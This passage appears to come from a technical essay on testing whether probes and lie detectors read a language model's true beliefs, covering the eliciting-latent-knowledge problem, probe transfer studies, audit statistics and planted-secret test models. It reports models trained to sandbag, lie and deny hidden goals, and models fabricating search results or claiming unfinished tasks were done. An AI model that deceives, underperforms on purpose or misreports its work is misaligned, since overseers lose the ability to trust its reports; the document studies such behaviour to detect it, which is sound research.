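The calculation assumes that the hard cases mislead people. If the human simulator would be right on 90% of them, ten correct answers multiply the odds by only 1.7 and raise the probability to 0.80. The calculation also treats the cases as independent, but ten versions of one camera trick are closer to a single case. It compares only two readouts, and a third, such as one for what an expert would conclude, might pass the same ten cases.

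Christiano and colleagues point out that mistakes in the easy labels favour the human simulator over the direct translator. If graders mislabel 100 of 10,000 easy cases, a perfect human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator matches only 9,900.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) proves a formal version of the objection. It shows that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if every piece of feedback is correct. The paper represents the agent's environment as a causal diagram in which developers can observe only some of the variables. In its example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rain and wind. The developers have no record of sunshine, so their feedback cannot depend directly on whether the sun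 shone.

The theorem is about agents that answer questions, but fitting a probe has the same weakness, because the labels test only the probe's outputs. The theorem rules out certainty, but it doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that training on easy questions would produce the honest reporter. They reject the method because they want one that works in the worst case, so a single coherent counterexample is enough to rule it out. A developer who can accept some risk still needs a reason to set the prior at 0.7 rather than 0.3. That reason could come from experiments on how probes behave when two readouts agree in training and then diverge, or from an argument about which readout a probe is likely to find.

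### Models with a known wrong answer

Mallen and colleagues built models for which they knew how the rival readout would answer. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which produced 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name Bob appeared. With Bob in the prompt, for instance, a model calls a sum right if its first digit is one too high, or places a city in the Northern hemisphere if its longitude is positive.

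A probe trained on Alice's prompts could learn either what is true or what the model is about to answer, because the two always agree there. On Bob's prompts they conflict whenever his rule gives a wrong answer. In the most demanding test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They summarized the results as

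share of gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's answers to Bob's prompts, and the ceiling from a probe trained on true labels for Alice's prompts. Averaged over models and datasets, the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best method, a linear probe applied to each question with both possible answers attached, reached 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling. It recovered 89% in the test that changed the name but not the difficulty. The probes had therefore mostly detected something closer to the truth than to the model's next answer.

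Results varied widely around the average. The same method recovered 92% of the gap on both the hemisphere questions and review sentiment, but only 49% on subtraction and 40% on science exam questions. The figure means little for the capitals and authors datasets, because their floors and ceilings were almost equal.

Probes on middle layers tended to follow the truth in Bob's prompts, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Ordinary probes with similar scores on Alice's easy questions could differ widely on Bob's hard ones, so easy scores were a poor way to choose between them. Mallen and colleagues propose using the earliest layer at which the probe's advantage over chance on held-out easy cases is at least 95% of the best layer's. This rule needs no labels for hard cases, although they devised it after seeing how the layers behaved in these experiments and in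 earlier work.

These results are good evidence against a readout that repeats whatever the model will output, but much weaker evidence against the human simulator. Bob's mistakes follow simple rules added late in training, whereas a language model has learned about human beliefs from its entire training text. The hard questions also have known answers, so a readout of what a well-informed person would conclude would score as well as a readout of what the model knows. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test on questions that human experts can't answer.

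### How far probes transfer

In early work, Hase and colleagues trained models on easy data by several methods, one of which fitted a linear classifier to the model's representations. The trained models often did nearly as well on hard questions as models trained on hard data. Because labels for hard questions are costly and often wrong, the researchers suggested that collecting easy data could be the better choice even when only hard questions matter. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* contrasts this finding with other work from 2024 in which hard training data did better, and criticizes earlier studies for mostly using a crude split into easy and hard.

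*How well do truth probes generalise?*, a forum report, tested about 1,500 linear probes on an older model, Llama-2-13b-chat, across 18 datasets. Of the probes on middle and late layers, 36% recovered more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probe trained on the new dataset. This measure is generous, because on a dataset with two possible answers, random guessing recovers 80% if the best probe is right only 62.5% of the time. A commenter asked whether the measure made ineffective probes look good, and the author replied that the best probes' accuracies had seemed sensible but were not in the write-up.

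Later studies disagree about how well the readouts generalize, partly because they test different models and different kinds of change. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on negated statements, but this failure seems to become less common in larger models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), truth probes transferred from plain statements to negated ones on all six topics for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and on none for Llama-2-7B. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), however, reports that linear probes for truthfulness often fail when the task changes, and suggests that models represent truthfulness differently in different domains.

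Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) come closest to the five-step procedure in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They built statements that take more and more steps to check. The factual ones range from "The city of Paris is in France" to claims about how many cities in a list belong to one country. The arithmetic ones contain one, two or three operations. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, barely better than chance. A probe trained on the five-city lists reached 0.82, so the activations did contain usable information about them. In arithmetic, a probe trained on statements with two operations stayed below 0.65 on statements with three.

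Poulis and colleagues' harder statements are also longer, and they acknowledge that length might explain some of the drop. They read activations only at the last token. They also tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for larger models. Even so, the failures appeared with only a few extra steps, on material as simple as the locations of cities, and they fit what Canavan and colleagues found when they hid the labels of hard tasks.

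Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, varied how different the training data were from the test data. They trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct. Their measure is 1 for a perfect ranking of reliable and unreliable answers and 0 for chance, and it can be negative. These are their results for short answers from Llama-3.1-8B:

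| Training data, compared with the test data | Probe on a middle layer | Probe on the last layer | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| A mix of other datasets, some on the same task | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset on the same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets on a different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One dataset on a different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

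The last column is the probability the model assigned to its own answer. This measure needs no training, so the wrong training data cannot make it worse. The middle-layer probe beat it only when the probe was trained and tested on the same dataset. A developer who tested only on that dataset would have preferred the probe and seen little difference between the two layers.

For long answers, the probability of the answer predicted correctness no better than chance, and the middle-layer probe's score fell from 0.32 on familiar data to 0.12 or less on other data. Some of that drop depends on the labels, because the probes held up considerably better when a language model was the judge in both training and evaluation. New probes still worked when Stacey and colleagues trained and tested them on the same kind of data. They conclude that the information remains in the activations but its relation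 to correctness changes.

In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that more powerful probes generally transferred worse than linear ones, perhaps because they pick up patterns peculiar to one dataset. This is a reason for caution when using nonlinear probes, such as Goodfire's, on data unlike their training data. Srey and colleagues also found only modest gains beyond 128 to 256 labelled examples on familiar data, so a developer with thousands of easy labels might do better to spend some of the labelling budget on more varied cases.

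A deception probe that works on one type of lie can fail on another. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five types of truth but failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, and a group of lies that the paper calls expectation-inverted. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted group had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types of truth, so it usually ranked false statements above true ones. Each probe had scored above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. A single probe trained on all the data did well on every kind.

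### Simplicity

Training might prefer the direct translator because it is simpler. Christiano and colleagues argue that the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people draw conclusions, while the direct translator needs only a way to look up each human concept in what the predictor has already computed. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) collects some supporting evidence. Neural networks tend to fit simpler functions first, and strong models trained on a weaker model's labels correct some of the weaker model's mistakes.

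In the Bayesian example, this argument affects the prior. In one common formal version, each extra bit needed to specify a readout halves its prior probability, so a prior of 0.7 against 0.3 corresponds to an advantage of only about 1.2 bits. An advantage of ten bits would give odds of 1,024 to 1, a larger shift than ten correct hard cases could provide. The argument could therefore matter a lot if a developer could count the bits, but the count depends on what the model already represents and how it does so.

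The human simulator might also be simpler than the direct translator. The direct translator has to be longer if the predictor represents the world in unfamiliar terms. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that models the world as low-level physics, where the direct translator would have to get from atoms to the number of people in a room. The human simulator gets no longer, because its length depends on how people think. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also discusses cases where the human simulator is both much simpler and much faster.

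The comparison may be even closer for a probe on a language model. If the model already represents what people would conclude, the probe doesn't need to model human reasoning. It can read the human conclusion with a single vector of weights, just as it would read the model's own view, so requiring the probe to be linear would not favour either.

A simple but wrong rule can also fit easy data well. Poulis and colleagues' probe for plain statements about cities was nearly perfect from layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On negated statements, its AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, so it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Graders' systematic errors are easy to learn for a similar reason. Harris and colleagues note that if graders regularly reward answers that agree with the user, agreement is a simple rule that explains many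 labels.

Christiano and colleagues also consider penalizing a reporter for the computation it uses. The direct translator could reuse work that the predictor has already done, whereas the human simulator must reason from the video. They think this is more promising, but only if the training questions are hard enough that simulating a person takes a lot of computation. A related penalty, similar in spirit to Mallen and colleagues' preference for early layers, would favour reporters that read early stages of the predictor's computation, before it has produced the video. The counterexample is a robber who first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. The predictor can then compute what people will believe before it can compute whether the theft takes place.

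### A concept the model already uses

If a model uses the same representation of truth for easy and hard questions, a probe that finds it on easy questions has a good chance of working on hard ones. The developer then only needs to assume that the model keeps using its own concept of truth on hard questions, and can test this even on unlabelled cases with interventions like those of Xu and colleagues.

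Experiments on the quirky models give some support to the idea that the concept a model uses is also the one that carries over from easy questions to hard ones. Mallen and colleagues' simplest probe subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. Changing activations along this direction affected the models' answers far more than changing them along the directions of two other kinds of probe. The simple probe also generalized better than ordinary linear classifiers from Alice's easy questions to her hard ones, though not from Alice to Bob. This is thin evidence, because it is a correlation across only a few methods.

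A probe trained on easy cases can miss a general concept that the model represents. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, a probe trained on every domain worked in all of them, so the activations contained at least one general direction. Probes trained on a single kind of lie did not find it. The researchers found it using labels from every domain, which a developer with unlabelled hard cases lacks. Probes also transferred better between ordinary truth and sycophancy in base models than in chat-trained models, so a concept that is general in one version of a model may be less general in the next.

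The model may also use the wrong concept. If it relies on what people believe for both easy and hard questions, the probe could pass the intervention test and still be a human simulator.

### A smooth trend across difficulty levels

Suppose a frozen probe is right on 97%, 96%, 95% and 94% of cases at four levels of difficulty. A straight line through these points predicts 90% at level eight. The developer can test the line by fitting it to the first three levels and predicting the fourth. If such predictions hold over many levels and several kinds of question, the developer can reasonably extend the line a little further. This test would catch a probe that slowly loses accuracy as statements get longer or facts more obscure.

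Extrapolating from easy cases is much less useful against the human simulator, which is accurate only as long as the graders can judge the cases. The labels stop at the same point, so the simulator could show the same accuracy at the four labeled levels and then collapse at level five, where there are no labels.

Sudden breaks also occur in far simpler settings. In Poulis and colleagues' factual tasks, probes trained and tested on the same task were almost perfect for single facts, negated facts, pairs of facts and lists of two cities. Their performance began to decline at lists of three, probably because the model can handle two cities by checking each fact separately, without counting. A developer whose labels stopped at two cities would have seen almost perfect performance on all four tasks and had no reason to expect the decline.

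Some hard cases differ from easy ones in kind as well as difficulty. Kamiński and colleagues took probes that could recognize single questions with missing information and applied them to conversations in which the user reveals the details one turn at a time. In the middle and late layers, where the probes had worked best, the AUROC was between 0.20 and 0.55 for three of the four models. Probes on the first layer or two did better, at 0.77 to 0.85, partly because of surface features of the text. In 74% to 98% of conversations, the frozen probe classified the user's information as sufficient one or two turns too early. A reward based on it would have encouraged the model to answer before the user had given enough information.

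## Getting trusted labels for some of the hard cases

In the Bayesian example, a developer could learn more from ten hard cases with trusted labels than from 10,000 easy ones. Such labels are normally unavailable, but a developer can get some by paying experts to study a sample, waiting for events to reveal the answers, searching records, hiding answers that experts already know, or training a model to keep a known secret. Each method supplies labels more readily for some kinds of hard case than for others, which limits what the results show about the rest.

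### Paying experts to label a random sample

The procedure resembles a financial audit:

1. Freeze the readout and its threshold.
2. Draw cases at random from those the readout will score. For a reward, these are answers that the policy writes during training.
3. Give each case to two experts who can't see the readout's score, and have them settle their disagreements.
4. Keep a record of every case that they could not settle.
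5. Compare the labels with the readout's verdicts.

If the readout is wrong on a fraction p of all cases, the probability of finding no errors in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate of about 3/n when no errors are found. For 300 cases with no errors, the bound is about 1%. One error raises it to about 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%.

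The same 300 labels are nearly useless for a rare concept. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is deceptive. A readout that classifies every answer as honest is wrong only 0.1% of the time, and it would usually get a perfect score because about 74% of random samples of 300 contain no deceptive answers. To show that a readout misses at most 1% of deceptive answers, the developer needs to test it on about 300 of them and find that it catches every one. The developer would have to label about 300,000 random answers to find that many.

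Choosing cases by their score helps a developer estimate precision but not recall. Imagine a million answers, 1,000 of them deceptive, and a readout that flags 2,000 answers, 800 of them correctly. By labelling 300 flagged answers, the developer can estimate the precision at about 40%, give or take five or six points. The other 200 deceptive answers are among the 998,000 that the readout did not flag. A random sample of 300 unflagged answers would probably (94%) include no deceptive ones, but the developer could then conclude only that the readout missed at most about 10,000, so the recall could be as low as 7%. To show that recall is at least two thirds, the developer would need to label about 7,500 random unflagged answers and find no deception. Even though the true recall is 80%, a sample of that size would contain no deceptive answers only about one time in five.

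Sampling more heavily just below the threshold, and weighting the results to compensate, helps somewhat because it finds more near misses. It doesn't make it easier to find deceptive answers that the readout scores as plainly honest.

At a hypothetical price of $50 per label, 300 labels would cost $15,000 and 300,000 would cost $15 million. Labels from a model are far cheaper. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, bought 3,766 labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o for about $2.43, or a fifteenth of a cent each. Each label says whether an answer to a science question meets one criterion on a list. They trained a linear probe to predict these labels from the activations of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, then used the probe's scores as the reward for training another model. That model's average score rose from 0.232 to 0.643, as graded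 by GPT-4o. When the reward came instead from a larger model that gave its verdicts in words, judging took 10.7 times as long and the trained model scored 0.594.

This is good value where GPT-4o is a competent grader. But the price is for questions GPT-4o can judge, so we can't use it to estimate the cost of labeling hard cases.

Even a random sample becomes biased if the experts can't settle every case in it. Suppose they can't settle 60 of the 300, and the readout is right on the other 240. The developer can then bound the error rate at about 1.2% for cases that experts can settle. But if the readout were wrong on all 60 unsettled cases, its overall error rate could be above 20%. A developer who drops those 60 and reports only the 1.2% may therefore understate the overall error rate.

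### Graders who make mistakes

The audit arithmetic assumes correct labels. Suppose instead that a readout gives the right yes-or-no verdict with probability a, the grader does so with probability g, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a·g + (1 − a)(1 − g).

A readout that is 95% accurate, scored by a grader who is 90% accurate, agrees with the grader 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of the time. It looks worse than the grader although it is better. A developer who knows g can correct for this:

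a = (agreement − (1 − g)) / (2g − 1) = (0.86 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.95.

A readout that copies the grader, mistakes included, agrees with it 100% of the time and, like the grader, is 90% accurate. The correction would put the readout's accuracy at 112.5%, which is impossible, so the developer can tell that the mistakes are not independent. But if a readout copies only some of the grader's mistakes, the correction may produce a plausible value. Without assuming independence, the developer knows only that the readout's error rate lies between the difference and the sum of two rates: how often the readout disagrees with the grader, and how often the grader is wrong. If a readout agrees with a 90% accurate grader 86% of the time, its error rate could be anywhere from 4% to 24%.

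Graders often make mistakes when labelling lies. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings. They asked a model a question neutrally, then asked it again under some pressure to lie, and looked for answers that contradicted the first. When GPT-5 judged these candidate lies again with full information, about 25% of the labels changed. For one type, in which a model judges a statement more kindly because it made the statement itself, 46% changed. Some of the mistakes arose because a hint of the user's opinion sometimes changes an answer at random, in either direction, and the original rule counted every change towards the user's view as a lie.

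GPT-5 was not a very reliable judge either. It agreed with a human annotator, one of the researchers, on 53 of 65 transcripts. The rate ranged from 6 of 10 for games to 10 of 10 for agreeing with the user, though samples of ten are too small to rank the categories. A majority vote of five judge models did no better, at 51 of 65. If the human was always right, a perfect lie detector scored against GPT-5 would appear to be about 82% accurate, and its score would not distinguish it from a detector that was only good at predicting GPT-5's labels.

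Xie and colleagues checked their grader, GPT-4o, in a similar way, by having team members review 600 of its judgments. The reviewers agreed with 90.9% of them, weighted by the importance of each criterion. They disagreed mostly about completeness and clarity, and less about facts. However, the judgments came from a general set of questions, not from the science questions that supplied the labels for the reward probe. A blind comparison is more relevant to the final result. People chose the trained policy's answer over the original model's on 72 of 100 examples, and GPT-4o chose it on 80.

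The choice of grader also affects the probe. Srey and colleagues trained probes to predict whether short answers were correct, using labels from three automatic sources: word overlap with a reference answer, a trained scoring model, and a language-model judge. Probes trained on the judge's labels had the highest AUROCs. The researchers recommend using a judge because a correct answer may share few words with the reference. But the same judge was their default source of correctness labels, so some of the advantage may come from the probes learning the judge's grading tendencies.

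Experts can check a cheap grader on a sample of its labels. The sample needs to include cases where the grader and the readout agree, because checking only disagreements, where one of the two must be wrong, would miss every error they share. If experts recheck 300 random agreements and find none wrong, the audit formula gives an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of shared errors among agreements.

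### Combining a few labels with many scores

A developer often wants an average over many answers, such as the share of a policy's answers that contain a lie. A small labelled sample gives an unbiased but imprecise estimate. The readout's scores on all the answers give a precise estimate that may be biased. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in a 2023 paper of that name, combines them:

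estimate = (average score over all N answers) + (average of label − score over the n labelled answers).

The second term measures the readout's bias and removes it. The variance of the estimate is

Var(score)/N + Var(label − score)/n,

compared with Var(label)/n for the labels alone. When N is very large, the method therefore helps if label − score varies less than the label itself.

Suppose a readout flags 11% of 100,000 answers as lies. Experts label a random 500 and find 45 lies. The readout flagged 40 of those lies and 20 honest answers, so it flagged 12% of the sample when only 9% were lies. Subtracting this three-point excess from 11% gives an estimate of 8%, with a 95% margin of about 2.0 points. The labels alone give 9%, with a margin of 2.5 points. Combining the readout with 500 labels is therefore as precise as using about 825 labels alone.

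A poor readout widens the margin but does not bias the estimate. Statisticians often multiply the scores by a weight chosen from the data, so that a useless readout does little harm. Still, the estimate can be trusted only if the 500 answers are a random sample of the 100,000, the developer did not fit the readout on them, and their labels are correct. If experts can label only the easy answers, the second term measures the readout's bias on those answers alone. If the readout copies a biased grader who also supplies the labels, label − score is always zero, and the margin shrinks to about 0.2 points around the grader's wrong average.

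The method also estimates only an average, so it could correct the average reward that a developer reports for a policy, but not the individual rewards used to train it.

### Waiting for answers or finding them in records

Some questions that no grader can answer today will have known answers later. A developer can use the readout to score a set of forecasts, store the scores with a date, and compare them with events a year later. The questions must resolve after the model's training data end, since otherwise the readout may only detect what the model remembers. They should also concern different events, because 300 forecasts about one election are closer to one independent case than to 300.

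A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability forecast was accurate. If a readout gives 100 independent forecasts a score of 0.7, about 70 should come true if the scores are accurate, but anything from 61 to 79 would be unsurprising.

The labels take little effort to collect, but they arrive late. After a year's wait, they validate the readout on the model as it was a year ago, and the developer may since have trained that model further or replaced it. Waiting also favours questions with short deadlines and precise wording, such as whether a policy will raise unemployment within six months by an official measure, rather than whether the policy is wise.

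In mathematics, the developer may not need to wait. A formal proof checker is a program that tests every step of a proof written in a precise language. If it accepts the proof, the label "this formal statement follows from the axioms" is about as trustworthy as a label can be. Someone must still confirm that the formal statement means the same as the claim in ordinary language. True claims are also easier to label this way than false ones, because failing to find a proof doesn't show that a claim is false. To get negative cases, the developer can use claims whose negation has a checked proof, or alter a step in a valid proof until the checker rejects it.

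Records can also hold facts that a text doesn't state, such as who wrote it, when and where. A reader can guess an author's age or gender, but a register records them without relying on anyone's judgment of the text. If a readout recovers such facts on texts where readers guess wrong, it cannot merely be copying the readers. Obscure authors make a better test, because the model may have seen a famous text together with its author's name. A good result for an author's age supports the method of fitting the readout more than it supports the readout a developer wants to use, such as a deception probe, which measures something different.

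Logs of a model's own actions are closer to that target. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) mention two examples in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 made up a report of search results, and OpenAI's o3 claimed to have completed tasks it had not done. We can easily tell from a log whether a model ran a search. The log is also decent evidence of what the model knew, because if no search was run, the text the model was working with contains no record of one. Smith and colleagues agree that actions make beliefs easier to infer, but they warn that apparent deception outside constructed tests may be harder to label, because it has more possible explanations, such as a habit learned in training.

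### Hiding the answers from weaker graders

Researchers can also make a question artificially hard. In sandwiching, they choose a task that a model does better than one group of graders but worse than experts. The graders supervise the model without the experts' help, and the researchers use the experts' answers only at the end, to score the result.

Bowman and colleagues tried this in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants answered exam questions and questions about texts too long to read in the time allowed, and they could consult a chat assistant that was often wrong. Participants using the assistant did substantially better than either the assistant alone or unaided people. The study used answer keys from existing datasets in place of experts.

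To validate a readout this way, a developer fits it with the weaker graders' labels and scores it against the hidden answers. Suppose the graders are right on 800 of 1,000 questions. A readout that copies them is 80% accurate. A better readout might be 90% accurate, both where the graders are right and where they are wrong. The two differ by 10 points overall but by 90 points on the 200 questions the graders got wrong, because the copy misses all of them and the better readout gets 180 right. These 200 questions are the most direct test for the human simulator described in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, and a developer should report results on them separately.

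Sandwiching takes little effort where an answer key exists, but a published key may be in the model's training data. The graders' mistakes also depend on how the researchers limited the graders' ability. People who lack time to read a text make different mistakes from experts misled by a persuasive false argument. A readout that merely predicts what experts would say also passes, because the hidden answers are expert opinions.

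Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, restricted lie detectors in a similar way. They used the test answers only for scoring and forbade any label or demonstration that required an understanding of the test cases, but allowed labels from unrelated data. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answers a multiple-choice question correctly when asked neutrally, but picks a wrong option when the user states a harmful purpose, such as stealing a neighbour's WiFi password. The testers have the right answer, and the model's response to the neutral version is evidence that the model knows it too.

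Another of their tests uses a cipher to create the gap in knowledge. They trained the same model to obey an additional instruction written in a simple letter-shifting code, and to deny knowing of any such instruction. An overseer who can't read the code can't tell that the denial is false. The model also obeyed coded instructions it had not seen in training, so it could evidently use their content. Cooney and colleagues are more cautious about the original version of this test, because they think a model might learn to match coded inputs to suitable outputs without having anything like a belief about the instruction.

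### Models with a planted secret

An expert or a record can establish that a claim is false, but seldom that the model believes it to be false. Researchers therefore try to plant the belief themselves. *Did you lie?* shows how to turn such models into a test:

1. Write an instruction that describes a hidden belief or habit, when it should affect answers, and what to say if anyone asks about it.
2. Have the model answer about 2,000 questions with this instruction in view, and lightly edit the answers so that they fit it.
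3. Remove the instruction and train the model on the edited answers.
4. Check on tasks unlike the training data that the secret still affects what the model does.
5. Ask questions about the secret, and control questions of the same form that the model can answer honestly.
6. Score both sets with a readout whose threshold was set elsewhere.

In one family of models, the secret is the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues wrote 78 questions about gender and 80 controls about other traits, such as age or hair colour. The models deny knowing any of the answers, but only their denials about gender are lies. A probe that responds to denials, or to personal questions in general, would fail to separate the two sets. Other models deliberately do badly on mathematics problems, but only in English. To check that this habit extended beyond the training questions, the researchers gave them disguised problems,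 such as a puzzle from a hedge fund job interview. On 94% of the problems, on average, the models wrote in their reasoning about underperforming.

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) contains an early version of the idea. It describes models fine-tuned on dialogues in which "Assistant 1" always tells the truth and "Assistant 2" always lies. Assistant 2 also lied in response to new questions, which the paper takes as evidence that the training taught the models to lie without overwriting their knowledge. This argument is sensible, since it is hard to see how a few dialogues could have replaced facts they never mentioned. But it doesn't show that the model internally represents its statement as false while it lies, and a readout of lying depends on that.

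Smith and colleagues had hoped that fine-tuning would let them avoid having to find out what a model believes, but concluded that it mostly doesn't. Ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour but may not change its beliefs. Researchers can instead train the model on many documents set in a fictional world where some claim is true. This only sometimes plants the belief, and works less well for implausible claims. Checking whether it worked takes the same methods as finding out any other belief. A model that confesses its secret when asked is too easy a test, but training it not to confess removes the researchers' simplest evidence that it holds the belief. Smith and colleagues suggest planting beliefs that affect other tasks, as the gender secret does, though this limits which beliefs a tester can use.

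This evidence varied across Wang and colleagues' three trained models. Besides the model with the coded instructions, they trained one to solve mathematics problems poorly unless the prompt contains a password. When they quoted its wrong solutions back to it without the password, its verdicts on them had an AUROC of 0.87. When they had the model write the user's next message, the imagined user reported a mistake after 77% of the wrong solutions, but also after 40% of the correct ones. The third model came from an earlier study, in which researchers trained it on documents about 52 invented biases of reward models, such as preferring chocolate in recipes. It learned to exploit the biases and to deny having any such goal, so its secret was about its own motives. Every method did much worse on this model, and Wang and colleagues say they don't know the best attainable score. A low score could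 mean that the detector is weak or that the model has only a vague idea of its own goal.

Asking the model whether a quoted transcript contained falsehoods reached an average AUROC of 0.82 across all five tests. The best method, which first trained the model on unrelated examples of honesty, reached 0.88. Linear probes for truth did worse than these simpler methods.

Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, mixes prompted lies with lies from trained models. It includes four open models trained to keep the gender secret, as well as models that answer reading questions badly when the prompt contains a phrase from a certain family. According to Cooney and colleagues, both activation probes and a method based on follow-up questions performed close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings. They also tested how firmly training had instilled the secrets in the benchmark's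 models. A model trained to believe that the user is male acted on that belief in 49% of new tasks.

Cooney and colleagues scored three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning. The first is a linear probe that averages its score over the answer. The second probe is trained on the activations at the point where the model answers "did you lie in the last message?" The third isn't a readout of activations in the usual sense. It asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and classifies the probabilities of the answers. These are their median results:

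| Detector | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, planted secrets | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, planted secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

On planted secrets, the first probe could still rank answers to some extent, but its threshold was almost useless. Cooney and colleagues had set each threshold to flag 1% of ordinary answers, which did not suit the new models. A reward that only compares answers might still use the remaining ranking ability, but one that depends on crossing the threshold would be close to random.

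A mismatched threshold also inflated a published result. An earlier study reported that the first kind of probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of honest ones. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the released code set the threshold from scores for single tokens, although the probe judged each whole answer by its average score. With the threshold set as the paper described, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers.

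Known answers become less reliable as a test the more they are used. In July 2026, according to EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, 19 teams spent a month competing to build the best lie detector, with a public leaderboard inspired by Liars' Bench. Such contests help find strong methods, but every submission reveals a little about the hidden labels. Chance also inflates the top score. If 100 detectors guess at random on 200 cases, half of which are lies, the best will be right about 59% of the time. The organizer of a known-answer test should therefore keep a second set of cases and use it only once.

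### How far the results carry over

The main objection to this approach is that the hard cases with labels may differ from those without. For expert labels, a developer can partly check for this by recording how much work each label took. If a readout is right on 96% of the cases that experts settled in an hour, 93% of those that took a day and 85% of those that took a week, it will probably do even worse on the cases they gave up on. Cases where experts changed their minds are even more useful, because a readout that predicts how a claim strikes people would match their first impression, while one that tracks the truth should match their final verdict more often.

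Casademunt and colleagues argue that a secret planted in a model may occupy a narrow part of it, so even a poor detector might find it. They instead used secrets that nobody had planted for a test, which they found in open models from Chinese developers, who train them to censor certain political topics. Qwen3-32B, for example, often says false things about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, but sometimes answers correctly. The researchers wrote 90 test questions and compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts, which they took from an uncensored model and checked with another model.

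Their results are more encouraging than those on planted secrets. When asked to classify its own answers as true or false, the censored model did nearly as well as an uncensored one. Linear probes trained on unrelated true and false statements were about as accurate and took less compute to run. The probes' accuracy is evidence against natural secrets being generally harder to detect than planted ones.

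But the way the researchers chose their questions limits what can be concluded from the test. From 960 candidates they kept the 100 on which the model's answers were least accurate, and they preferred questions that it sometimes answered truthfully to ones that it always refused. They did so because the occasional true answer is their evidence that the model knows the truth, but as a result the test could not include a secret that the model never reveals. The censorship is also natural only in the sense that the researchers didn't put it there. Other developers trained it into the model, so it may still resemble a planted secret more than a lie that no one deliberately trained a model to tell.

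Cooney and colleagues' results suggest that the way a secret gets into a model matters. When they put the gender secret in the prompt as an instruction to models that had not been fine-tuned on it, the "did you lie?" probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85. On the fine-tuned models, its median was 0.65. They infer that fine-tuning, not the type of lie, probably caused the drop. The planted secret was harder to detect in this comparison, the opposite of what Casademunt and colleagues feared. A score on planted secrets is therefore not a safe upper or lower bound on the score for natural ones.

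The type of lie also matters. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to judge whether a transcript contained a lie. These were text classifiers, not probes, but they faced the same problem. Training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data, but on new types it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. A detector trained on models that denied being able to draw with text characters also worked on models that played chess badly on purpose, but detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to roleplay. Superficial resemblance predicted transfer better than the researchers' own categories of lies did.

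A developer should therefore plant several kinds of secret in several ways, exclude some combinations of secret and method from the fitting, and report the worst result along with the average. The relevant sample size is then the number of kinds of secret, not the number of questions. Cooney and colleagues' 13 models contain seven kinds, planted by a single method in two closely related base models. If a readout had detected all seven, it could still fail on up to 35% of kinds of secret under the audit formula. This bound assumes that the seven are a random sample of the secrets a model might keep, but the researchers chose secrets they could plant and verify.

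## Checking a readout by logical consistency, without labels

A statement and its negation can't both be true. A developer may not know whether raising the minimum wage will increase unemployment, but if a readout gives both "it will" and "it won't" a score of 0.9, at least one of the scores is wrong. There are many other rules of this kind. If A is true and B is true, so is "A and B". If answer A is better than answer B, then B is not better than A. A developer can check whether a readout follows these rules without knowing the right answer, in hard cases as well as easy ones.

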